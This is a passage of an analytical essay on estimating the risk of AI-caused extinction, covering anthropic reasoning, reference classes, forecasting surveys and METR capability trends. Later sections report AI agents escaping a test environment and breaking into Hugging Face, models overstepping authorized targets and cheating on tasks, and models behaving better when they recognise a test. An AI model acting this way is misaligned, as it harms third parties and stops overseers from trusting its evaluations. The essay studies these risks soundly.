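Vermeer qualifies the argument, writing that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone. He does not think this justifies stopping AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits, but he supports AI safety research.

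His method is also open to objection, because the team considered three dangers that people already worry about, and an AI much more capable than people might find a fourth. A similar team asked in 1932 to list the ways of destroying a city would not have included an atomic bomb, and that omission would have been weak evidence that no such weapon was possible.

Another objection is that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once. If it controlled the world's industry and nobody could take that control back, it could track down isolated communities over decades or change the environment until people could no longer live in it.

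This second objection is a good reason to worry about extinction, but it does not support the shadow argument. If extinction took decades, there would be observers for most of that time, and they would know that something had gone badly wrong. Selection could hide only a catastrophe that killed everyone quickly, and Vermeer's evidence makes quick extinction the least plausible kind.

### Whether AI systems count as observers

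Selection could hide a world of machines from every observer only if the machines were not observers themselves. Nobody knows whether an AI system could be conscious, and consciousness may not be what matters here. If Thomas is right, whether the machines would be observers doesn't affect what we can infer from survival. Jack's evidence about eruptions is equally good whether the witness on Mars is a person or a camera.

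The answer matters much more to people who reason as if they were random observers. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* illustrates this with people who wake up in numbered rooms after a coin toss. On heads, humans occupy rooms 1 to 10 and the other rooms are empty. On tails, chimpanzees also occupy many of the other rooms. If you wake up as a human in one of the first ten rooms and your observer class includes chimpanzees, heads is nearly certain, because on tails you would probably have been a chimpanzee. If your observer class excludes them, the chance of heads is still one half. AI systems could take the place of the chimpanzees in this argument, and people disagree about whether to include them in the observer class.

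Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, includes them and draws a striking conclusion. By superintelligent AI he means AI that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. If anyone creates one such AI, people or other AI systems will create many.
2. If there are many, most of the conscious experience that ever exists will be theirs.
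3. We should expect our own experience to be fairly typical, so most experience probably does not belong to superintelligent AI.

He concludes that we will probably not create one. Suppose, for instance, that two futures seem equally likely, one in which conscious AI has 99.9% of all experience and one in which it has none. A randomly chosen experience would be human only one time in a thousand in the first future, but always in the second. Learning that you are human would therefore cut the probability of the first future from 50% to about 0.1%.

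Pereira has to explain why we are not insects or mice, which vastly outnumber us. He suggests weighting each moment of experience by how much consciousness it contains, so that a human moment counts for more than a mouse's. He admits that nobody knows whether this is enough to make humans typical. Φ, a measure from one theory of consciousness, might eventually settle the question.

Pereira also considers two ways to avoid the conclusion. The first is that superintelligent AI systems might run simulations full of people like us, so that human experience remained common. He thinks this is unlikely because the simulations would use too much computing power. The second is the philosopher John Searle's argument that a digital computer only manipulates symbols and so cannot understand anything. Pereira replies that a single neuron doesn't understand anything either, and that even if Searle is right,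 people might build a conscious machine more like a brain.

A more serious problem is that we already know when we live. Pereira defends counting future minds with an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand people do in a later century. A recipient who doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one. But we know that we live before any superintelligent AI. Everyone alive now would exist whether or not people built such an AI later, just as the three early recipients would exist whatever happened to the other five thousand.

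Pereira acknowledges this difference in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020), but he still prefers to include all forms of consciousness in the reference class because any narrower limit seems arbitrary to him. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* argues that such puzzles arise when people deliberately leave out things they know, such as the date.

The conclusion also depends on which theory of anthropic reasoning is correct. A reader replying to *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, which makes a similar argument, considers a future with 10³⁹ times as many observers, nearly all of them AI systems. Under the self-indication assumption, we should first treat that future as 10³⁹ times as likely, because it contains that many more observers. Finding that we are human then makes it 10³⁹ times less likely, so the two adjustments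 cancel.

Even if Pereira is right, his argument applies only to futures in which conscious AI is common, so it does not show that we are safe from AI. Suppose someone considers three futures equally likely: people never build superintelligent AI, unconscious AI kills everyone, or conscious AI replaces us. Ruling out the third lowers the chance of a catastrophe from two in three to one in two, but raises the chance that unconscious AI kills everyone from one in three to one in two. Pereira also mentions that we might fail to build superintelligent AI because we destroy ourselves first.

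### What selection takes from each record

Selection effects can weaken the technology record most, because that record is about extinction. But it was weak evidence to begin with. Surviving three extinction-capable technologies lowered the probability of a 10% hazard only from 50% to 42% when the alternative was a 0.1% hazard. Someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow should return that probability to 50%.

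Survivors would still have evidence from near-misses. If disasters that could kill everyone or almost everyone, depending on luck, were common, survivors should find many narrow escapes in their past. A reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out that scientists know of few, if any, natural disasters that nearly caused human extinction. Near-misses are less informative about a technology that would either do nothing or kill everyone at once, because it would leave no narrow escapes to find.

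Selection effects weaken the evidence from the AI record much less, because most of the catastrophes it covers would leave survivors to record them. The fact that AI has not killed a large share of humanity is therefore ordinary evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the AI systems built so far were to kill that many people.

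## Whether AI should be compared with tools or with new intelligent agents

Humanity's survival of past technologies lowers the estimated risk of AI only if AI resembles those technologies. People who fear AI often compare it instead to a new, more intelligent species, and new species have a much worse record than new inventions.

Choosing whether to compare AI with tools or with new intelligent agents is an example of the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a driver is to crash this year. She is from Leeds, is under 25 and drives an electric car, and each of these groups of drivers has a different accident rate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the choice of data might change such an estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate.

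The choice matters far more for AI. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for past frequencies that could serve as a starting estimate of the chance that AI more capable than people would cause human extinction within fifty years. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.)

| What AI is compared with | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
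|---|---|---|
| A newly arrived, more capable species | 0% to 67% | 6.7% |
| A past invention that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| A consumer product with a serious defect | Almost 0% to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems built by 2023 | 0% to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| A known extinction threat, such as an asteroid | 0% to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. The figure for past inventions also comes entirely from a neutral starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, because no invention has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the comparison with species. His starting estimate for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. He calls the exercise rough and encourages readers to adjust the result in light of other arguments.

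### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best-known version of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while remaining a tool that people control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that warnings about AI rely on a confused idea of intelligence, often placing animals, people and future machines on a single scale with the machines far above us. They doubt that such a scale exists, and they think intelligence matters less than power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In a sense, we are already superintelligent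 compared with them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI would increase our power in the same way, so we should compare a future AI with people who have AI to help them, not with people working alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could be dangerous if it gained enough power, and they want to keep it from gaining that power. Engineers already know many ways to limit what a machine can do, such as monitoring it, installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and limiting a program's access to what its task requires. Many people who fear superintelligence hope instead to give AI the right goals, because they assume that a capable enough AI would gain power whatever we did.

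Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. An AI might instead behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an important engineering problem, and they think developers have an advantage because developers can examine the inside of the system and use other AI to look for deception.

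History provides some support for the essay's view that the changes will be slow. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electricity, because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. A similar delay with AI would give people time to find and correct mistakes. But the essay leaves out military AI, where governments may have the strongest reasons to give machines dangerous powers quickly.

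Calling AI "normal" also combines a description of today's AI, a prediction about future AI and advice about how to treat it. The advice could be good even if the prediction is wrong. If companies ignore the advice and give AI systems wide powers with little supervision, their choices could make AI stop resembling a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a reply to their critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that human choices could still produce radically different futures.

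In the same reply, they say their view does not depend on AI progress slowing down. They think the limits on AI's power lie mostly outside the technology, in laws, habits and institutions, so a new model shouldn't change anybody's mind, whether it is disappointing or impressive. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

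Their critics doubt that outside limits would be enough. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that people can control advanced AI without giving it the right goals. (The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people.) A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, argues that even the Industrial Revolution may be too small a comparison. When machines took over physical work, people could still earn a living from mental work, and it is unclear what they would do if machines took over that too.

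### The second species argument

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) argues that people control the Earth because their intelligence lets them cooperate in large societies and use advanced technology. If AI becomes better than people at these things and does not want to obey them, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species". Ngo calls this the second species argument, and in the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles* he breaks it into steps:

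1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.
2. These systems will act independently in pursuit of large, long-term goals.
3. Their goals will by default conflict with ours, because our desires are complicated and our methods of shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. Such systems would end up in control of humanity's future.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar argument, which he calls the gorilla problem. As Campanella (2024) explains, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by chance, to the human lineage. Humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world, and what happens to gorillas now depends mostly on us.

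Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that no single scale of intelligence fits AI. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while a chess program can plan very well but has no memory. He still expects general-purpose AI to far exceed people in many areas, because computers are faster and have more memory. Rejecting the scale therefore does not refute the argument for catastrophe risk, which requires only that AI would be better than people at whatever keeps people in control.

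The danger Russell describes comes from a very capable machine that pursues an objective people gave it but described badly. His argument doesn't require AI to become conscious or to hate us. He compares the problem to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sometimes summarizes the argument as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He finds it intuitively useful but says it is very far from airtight. Comparisons with animals mainly support the fourth step, that more capable agents tend to end up in control. They do not show that AI will have long-term goals of its own or that those goals will conflict with ours. Most of the tool view's objections are to those earlier steps.

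### What happened to those who were displaced

The historical cases are less simple than the argument makes them sound, because the newcomers' abilities were rarely the only cause.

Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans began to spread through Europe. Modern humans may have outcompeted them for food and territory. But Neanderthals lived in small, scattered and often inbred groups, and the climate was unstable, so even a slight disadvantage might have been enough to wipe them out. They also had children with modern humans, and most people outside Africa get roughly 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Researchers disagree about how much each factor mattered, and nobody has shown that modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals.

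The case of large animals is clearer. Freitas-Groff cites an estimate that about half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after people arrived. People reached the Americas around the time the last ice age was ending, so it is hard to separate the effects of hunting there from those of a changing climate. The two are easier to separate on islands. New Zealand's moa, which were giant flightless birds, had survived the ice ages but disappeared within a couple of centuries of the first human settlement. Many researchers think people were the main cause of the losses worldwide, although debate continues about particular continents and species.

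By some estimates, nine in ten indigenous people in the Americas died after Europeans arrived, one of the worst population collapses in history. Diseases to which they had no immunity, such as smallpox and measles, killed a very large share of them. War, forced labour and the seizure of land killed many more and made it harder for communities to recover. Bostrom remarks that inventions made elsewhere have destroyed some civilizations. That may be true of other peoples, but it fits the Americas less well because much of the damage there came from germs, which are not inventions.

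This case partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they conquered but had more power from their ships, steel, guns and large states. But the case also shows that a group can lose control of its land to people who are no more intelligent, so AI might not need to be vastly more intelligent than us to displace us.

The three groups suffered different fates. The moa are extinct, Neanderthals survive only as traces in our DNA, and tens of millions of indigenous people live in the Americas today. Gorillas are endangered but alive. If AI treated people as people treat gorillas, humanity would survive but permanently lose control of its future, which still counts as an AI catastrophe. Freitas-Groff's estimates also vary by outcome. His starting estimates for how much of our resources AI would take over range from 5% to 60%, far above those for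 extinction.

### How well AI fits the agent class

People who make the second species argument may have picked examples that ended badly. Mice, rats, crows and pigeons have benefited from human civilization. Carlsmith also points out, in a passage Freitas-Groff quotes, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled their fate. If the reference class includes every species that was more intelligent than its neighbours, and not just humans, most of its members never wiped out another species.

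Freitas-Groff tries to correct for this by dividing the human record among other intelligent species. As far as he knows, none of them has driven another to extinction.

| Members of the class | Average share of megafauna species that each wiped out |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| The 8 species of great ape, including humans | 6% |
| The 450 or so species of primate | 0.1% |

So a single fact about the past can support almost any estimate of the danger. The smallest figure is hard to take seriously as an estimate for AI, because a monkey is a poor model of something that can outthink people. But the largest generalizes from a single species. Freitas-Groff also looked at mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no measurable effect. The danger therefore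 depended heavily on what the animal ate, which suggests that the danger from an AI would depend heavily on its goals.

Another difference is that people are designing AI. Gorillas could not choose our ancestors' goals, test their obedience or shut them down. AI developers can train a system, study its internal workings and refuse to release it, so they have a much better chance than any displaced species had. How much better depends on whether their methods work on systems more capable than the developers. Historical cases provide no evidence on this because no displaced group had such methods.

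AI would also compete with us differently. Modern humans and Neanderthals hunted the same animals, but an AI does not eat or need farmland, and it cannot infect us with a disease it carries. Freitas-Groff replies that disease, predation and over-harvesting are all cases of one species moving into an ecosystem and using it without regard for its neighbours. AI needs land, metals and electricity, so it could conflict with us over resources, but anyone who makes this reply must show that AI would want enough of them to endanger us.

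### Dogs, companies and states

Other comparison classes, such as dogs, fit AI better in one respect and worse in another. People created dogs from wolves by choosing which animals could breed, much as developers keep the versions of an AI that behave well. Dogs are agents with goals of their own, and they have lived among us for thousands of years with few disasters. But people have always been cleverer than dogs, and if AI became cleverer than people, we would be in the dogs' position. There are hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves, so being useful to a more capable species can help a species become more numerous, though dogs do not decide whether they may breed.

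Companies and states are closer to what people fear from AI, because they can do things no individual can, and their members do not fully control them. Russell defines an agent as something that perceives and acts, which includes both. His definition also includes thermostats, so the same object can be both a tool and an agent. According to Freitas-Groff, organized groups control between 5% and 50% of resources, depending on what one counts. States killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, but none has threatened the whole species, except perhaps through its weapons.

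However, companies and states are made up of people. A government that wanted to kill everyone would need soldiers and officials, and most would refuse. An AI that could run power stations and factories without human workers would not face that limit. Humanity's survival alongside states is therefore some evidence that it would survive AI that depends on human cooperation, but much weaker evidence that it would survive AI that does not.

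Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, prefer to group AI with markets, bureaucracies and other institutions that people use to organize knowledge and coordinate their actions. They criticize writers on AGI for treating it as a kind of philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions. On their comparison, AI could do great harm without wanting anything, as a bad bureaucracy does.

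### The AI agents of 2026

In 2023 most people used AI through chatbots, which answered a question and then waited for another. Chatbots fitted the tool class well, because a person had to act on the answer before anything else happened. Companies now also run AI agents, which choose their own intermediate steps, use other software and can work for hours on one task.

AI agents can escape the environments meant to contain them. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, describe how two of OpenAI's models got out of a sealed test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter nevertheless reject OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that we have entered the singularity, the point at which machines start to transform the world faster than people can follow.

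The break-in challenges one part of the tool view, Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that badly behaved systems will fail in minor tests before anybody trusts them with something important. The system did behave badly in a test, but the test itself harmed another company. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had given its agents too much access, which the engineering methods they recommend should prevent.

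The agents still lacked most of what makes a new species dangerous. They were working on a task people had set, they were not pursuing goals over months or years, and OpenAI could shut them down. They were more like a contractor who breaks into a neighbour's house to finish a job sooner. So the AI of 2026 fits the tool class less well than the AI of 2023 did, but it does not yet fit the species class.

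### Estimating the risk when the class is uncertain

Somebody who is unsure which class AI belongs to does not have to choose one. She can give each class a weight, which is her probability that it is the right guide, and then average the rates. For illustration, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if AI belongs with new intelligent agents and 0.1% if it belongs with tools, and she gives the agent class a weight of 10%. Her estimate is

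0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 3.1%

In a thousand imaginary worlds, AI would be agent-like in a hundred and tool-like in nine hundred. About thirty of the agent-like worlds would suffer a catastrophe, but only about one of the tool-like worlds would. The table shows how her estimate changes with the weight given to the agent-like case.

| Weight on the agent class | Chance of catastrophe | Share of that chance from the agent class |
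|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 23% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 75% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 50% | 15% | 99.7% |

At a weight of 10%, further evidence that tools are safe would barely change her estimate, which would fall only from 3.1% to 3% even if the rate for tools were zero. This is why optimists and pessimists can argue at length about electricity and trains without changing each other's minds. An optimist would do better to argue that AI is very unlikely to be like a new species, or that even a new species would be less dangerous if we had designed it.

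New evidence can change the weight on the agent class through Bayes' rule. If something like the Hugging Face break-in were three times as likely if AI belongs in that class as if it does not, the weight would rise from 10% to 25%, and the estimate from 3.1% to 7.6%. The factor of three is invented, and someone who blames the break-in on careless engineers would choose a number closer to one.

People can abuse this method by inventing a class with a terrible record. Someone could call AI a "successor", count only successors that replaced what came before them, and get a rate of 100%. Giving this class even a 1% weight would add one percentage point to the estimated risk, though the class is worthless as evidence because its definition includes the outcome. A class deserves weight only if people can tell what belongs in it without knowing how each case ended, and if its members share with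 AI whatever caused the harm.

The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged. Freitas-Groff gets a fifty-year average of about 4% when he adds up the weighted estimates, but about 0.03% when he uses a geometric mean, which multiplies odds together, so a few tiny numbers can greatly lower the result. In the example above, a geometric mean would give 0.2% instead of 3.1%. Forecasters often use the geometric mean to combine several people's opinions, but the ordinary average is correct for someone who thinks that one of two classes is the right guide and does not know which, as counting the worlds shows.

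Treating the classes as rivals also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Their reason is that a mixture of their view and the one in *AI 2027* may not be coherent. An estimate of 3% therefore mostly reflects a small chance that AI is very dangerous, rather than a moderately dangerous kind of AI.

### What forecasters have concluded

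Freitas-Groff defends starting from past frequencies because this works well in other kinds of forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that such forecasts are usually more realistic than those based on the details of a case. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that the best forecasters typically start with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, and then adjust it.

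The most elaborate attempt to apply such skills to human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It brought together experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. Because the answers could not be scored until 2100, the organizers rewarded people partly for predicting what other participants would say.

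| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.25% | Close to 0% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Upper quartile | 12% | 1% |

The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

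Months of argument changed few minds, and a follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to broader differences in worldview. In the illustration above, a 10% weight on the agent class gives a risk of about 3%, matching the experts' estimate, and a 1% weight gives about 0.38%, matching the superforecasters'. The forecasters did not calculate their answers this way, but the illustration shows how a modest disagreement about what AI resembles could produce an eightfold difference in estimated risk.

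These forecasts predate most of the systems that people now worry about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which both experts and superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would drive a major harmful event by 2050. Such an event could be far smaller than extinction, so the result can't be compared with the tournament's figures. Respondents also answered questions about particular scenarios for AI progress, which were meant to help separate the danger of rapid progress from the danger people would expect anyway.

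### Whether any number is justified

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- **From past cases.** Extinction by AI is unlike anything that has happened, and they think the extinction of animals or the history of industry can tell us nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
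- **From a theory.** Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
- **From personal judgement.** The participants in the tournament mostly speculated as anybody might, and their answers differed enormously.

A forecaster's good track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet to be 95% sure of telling that she was the worse forecaster, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

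They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. But the astronomers were right to take the 2% seriously until then. The research on AI may take much longer, and companies are building the systems in the meantime.

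*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that giving probabilities makes people accountable, since others can check who predicts AI progress well. It recommends using them alongside other methods, such as scenario planning. A government that refuses to give a number still has to decide how to respond to the risk of human extinction from AI. If it does nothing, it is acting as if the risk is too small to justify the effort of reducing it.

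Narayanan and Kapoor's best point is about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that "a forecaster feels it is 3%" is not such a reason. This holds even if 3% is the best available guess. They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using it.

The argument that no class of past events fits AI applies equally to low and high estimates of the risk. If it is right, nobody can use the safety of earlier inventions to show that the risk is 0.1%, or the extinction of the moa to show that it is 30%. Someone who accepts this has to judge the danger from what AI systems can do, what they are likely to do, and how well people can control them.

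## Why safety with weaker AI may not carry over to stronger AI

Future AI systems will probably be more capable than any that people have used so far. If the danger depends on capability, decades of using weaker AI without a catastrophe may provide little evidence about the safety of stronger AI, even though past AI might seem to be the closest comparison.

### The chicken and the turkey

Bertrand Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Nassim Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, tells a similar story about a turkey. A farmer feeds it for a thousand days, and each meal increases its statistical confidence that people care about its welfare. On day 1,001, the farmer kills it.

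The turkey's record of a thousand feedings is accurate. If every day carried the same danger, it would be sensible to use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next day will be different at 1 in 1,002. But farmers kill turkeys when the birds are fat enough or a holiday is near, so the danger depends on the turkey's weight and the date, both of which were changing throughout the record.

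A turkey is just as likely to get a thousand daily meals on a farm that kills its turkeys on day 1,001 as in a sanctuary that never kills them. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the turkey cannot learn from its meals which place it lives in. Taleb calls this the inverse problem. Many different probability distributions fit the same observations but can give completely different predictions.

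Taleb, a former trader, was writing during the 2008 financial crisis. Someone had sold his friend a package of risky home loans by arguing that thirty years of history showed the trade was safe. The turkey could not have learned the farmer's plans from any number of meals, because a longer record gives a better estimate only when the danger is steady.

Anyone can tell a story like this about any regularity, including the sunrise, so the story alone is no reason to doubt that a regularity will continue. Russell didn't think it was either. In *On Induction*, the chapter with the chicken, he says that someone who has seen many white swans and no others might have a perfectly sound argument that all swans are probably white. She should become less confident if she learns a further fact, such as that colour varies greatly within many species.

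Russell also thought that science progresses by replacing rules that have exceptions with rules that have none. Balloons are an exception to the rule that unsupported things fall, but not to the law of gravitation. The chicken needed a rule that explained both its feeding and its death, perhaps that farmers feed chickens as long as the birds are worth more alive than dead.

The danger from AI depends on how capable it is. Nobody thinks a weak system such as a chess program could take over the world, but people disagree about what happens as systems become much more capable.

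### A hazard that depends on capability

Consider two simple hypotheses. On the always-safe hypothesis, AI has no chance of causing a catastrophe at any level of capability. On the threshold hypothesis, AI is safe below some level, but above it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the threshold hypothesis is true, the chance of having had no catastrophe so far is

0.8ʸ

where *y* is the number of years that AI has spent above the threshold. Years below the threshold do not appear in the formula. They have a likelihood ratio of 1, whether there have been five of them or seventy.

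Suppose someone gives the threshold hypothesis a 30% chance of being true. She thinks that, if it is true, there is a 10% chance that AI crossed the threshold two years ago and a 90% chance that it has not crossed it yet. The chance of a clean record on the threshold hypothesis is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.964

Imagine a thousand worlds. AI is always safe in 700 of them and becomes dangerous past some threshold in the other 300. AI crossed the threshold two years ago in 30 of those 300 worlds, and about 11 of the 30 have since had a catastrophe. That leaves about 989 worlds without a catastrophe, of which about 289 have a threshold. The absence of a catastrophe so far should therefore lower the probability that a threshold exists from 30% to about 29%.

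The table shows how the result depends on how likely it is that AI crossed the threshold two years ago, if there is one.

| Chance that AI crossed it two years ago | Chance of a clean record, if there is a threshold | Belief in a threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 10% | 96% | 29% |
| 50% | 82% | 26% |
| 100% | 64% | 22% |

Even two years without a catastrophe, both certainly above the threshold, would leave her probability for the threshold hypothesis at 22%. It would take more than nine such years to lower it to 5%, and if the hypothesis were true, humanity would have only about a 12% chance of getting through them without a catastrophe.

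None of this supports the threshold hypothesis. The 30% and the 20% are invented, and someone who started at 1% would stay at about 1%. Believing in a threshold requires some other reason, such as an argument about what more capable systems could do and would try to do.

### How fast capability has moved

AI has improved very quickly, so it has only a short record at any given level. If it had stayed at about the same level for decades, its record would tell us a lot about AI at that level.

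METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures their capability with a "time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then estimates how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the human working time for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time.

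The first four rows of this table come from METR (2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the last row comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
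| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | Too long to measure reliably |

The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years, an increase of more than 270 times, or about eight doublings. It doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days counting only from 2023, and every 89 days counting only from 2024. If it doubles every four months, last year's best systems had an eighth of the horizon of this year's. People have used AI for decades, but only about one year of that record involves systems with at least an eighth of the horizon of today's best.

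These figures are much less exact than they look. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in January's set had measured human completion times, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting errors in task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

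By June the result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if it counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these numbers robust.

A long horizon on software tasks also doesn't imply a long horizon on other tasks. METR (2026) notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

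*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

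In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend suggests, and that the gap is growing. His evidence includes OpenAI's measurements of its own work. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

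Naam may be right that the charts exaggerate what AI can do at work, but capability is rising on his preferred measure too. This rise makes the older part of the AI record a poor guide to the safety of stronger AI. It does not show that AI is near a dangerous threshold, because nobody knows where on METR's scale such a threshold would be. If taking control of the world depends more on judgement than on programming, the horizons may overstate how close AI is to being able to do it.

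Progress may also be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a METR study of Anthropic's internal data concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. If METR is right, people will have even less time to learn about each level of capability before AI reaches the next.

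### Good behaviour under observation

In the threshold model, AI below the threshold is harmless because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. A system could also have a clean record because it behaves well only when people are watching. Until it has a chance to act unobserved, its record will be the same as a safe system's.

AI developers and outside testers have found that advanced models can often tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Some models write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and some behave better when they do. In some experiments, models behaved worse after researchers suppressed the internal activity that seems to represent this suspicion. The effects vary between models, and a model that mentions being tested might have behaved just as well without suspecting it.

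This makes good test results harder to interpret. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

The improvement could be real. But suppose Astra never oversteps when it suspects a test, and would still overstep 48% of the time otherwise. How strongly a perfect score supports the claim that Astra is safe would then depend on how often it recognizes tests.

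| Share of tests the model recognizes | Chance of catching it in one test | Chance of 100 clean tests in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 0.48% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

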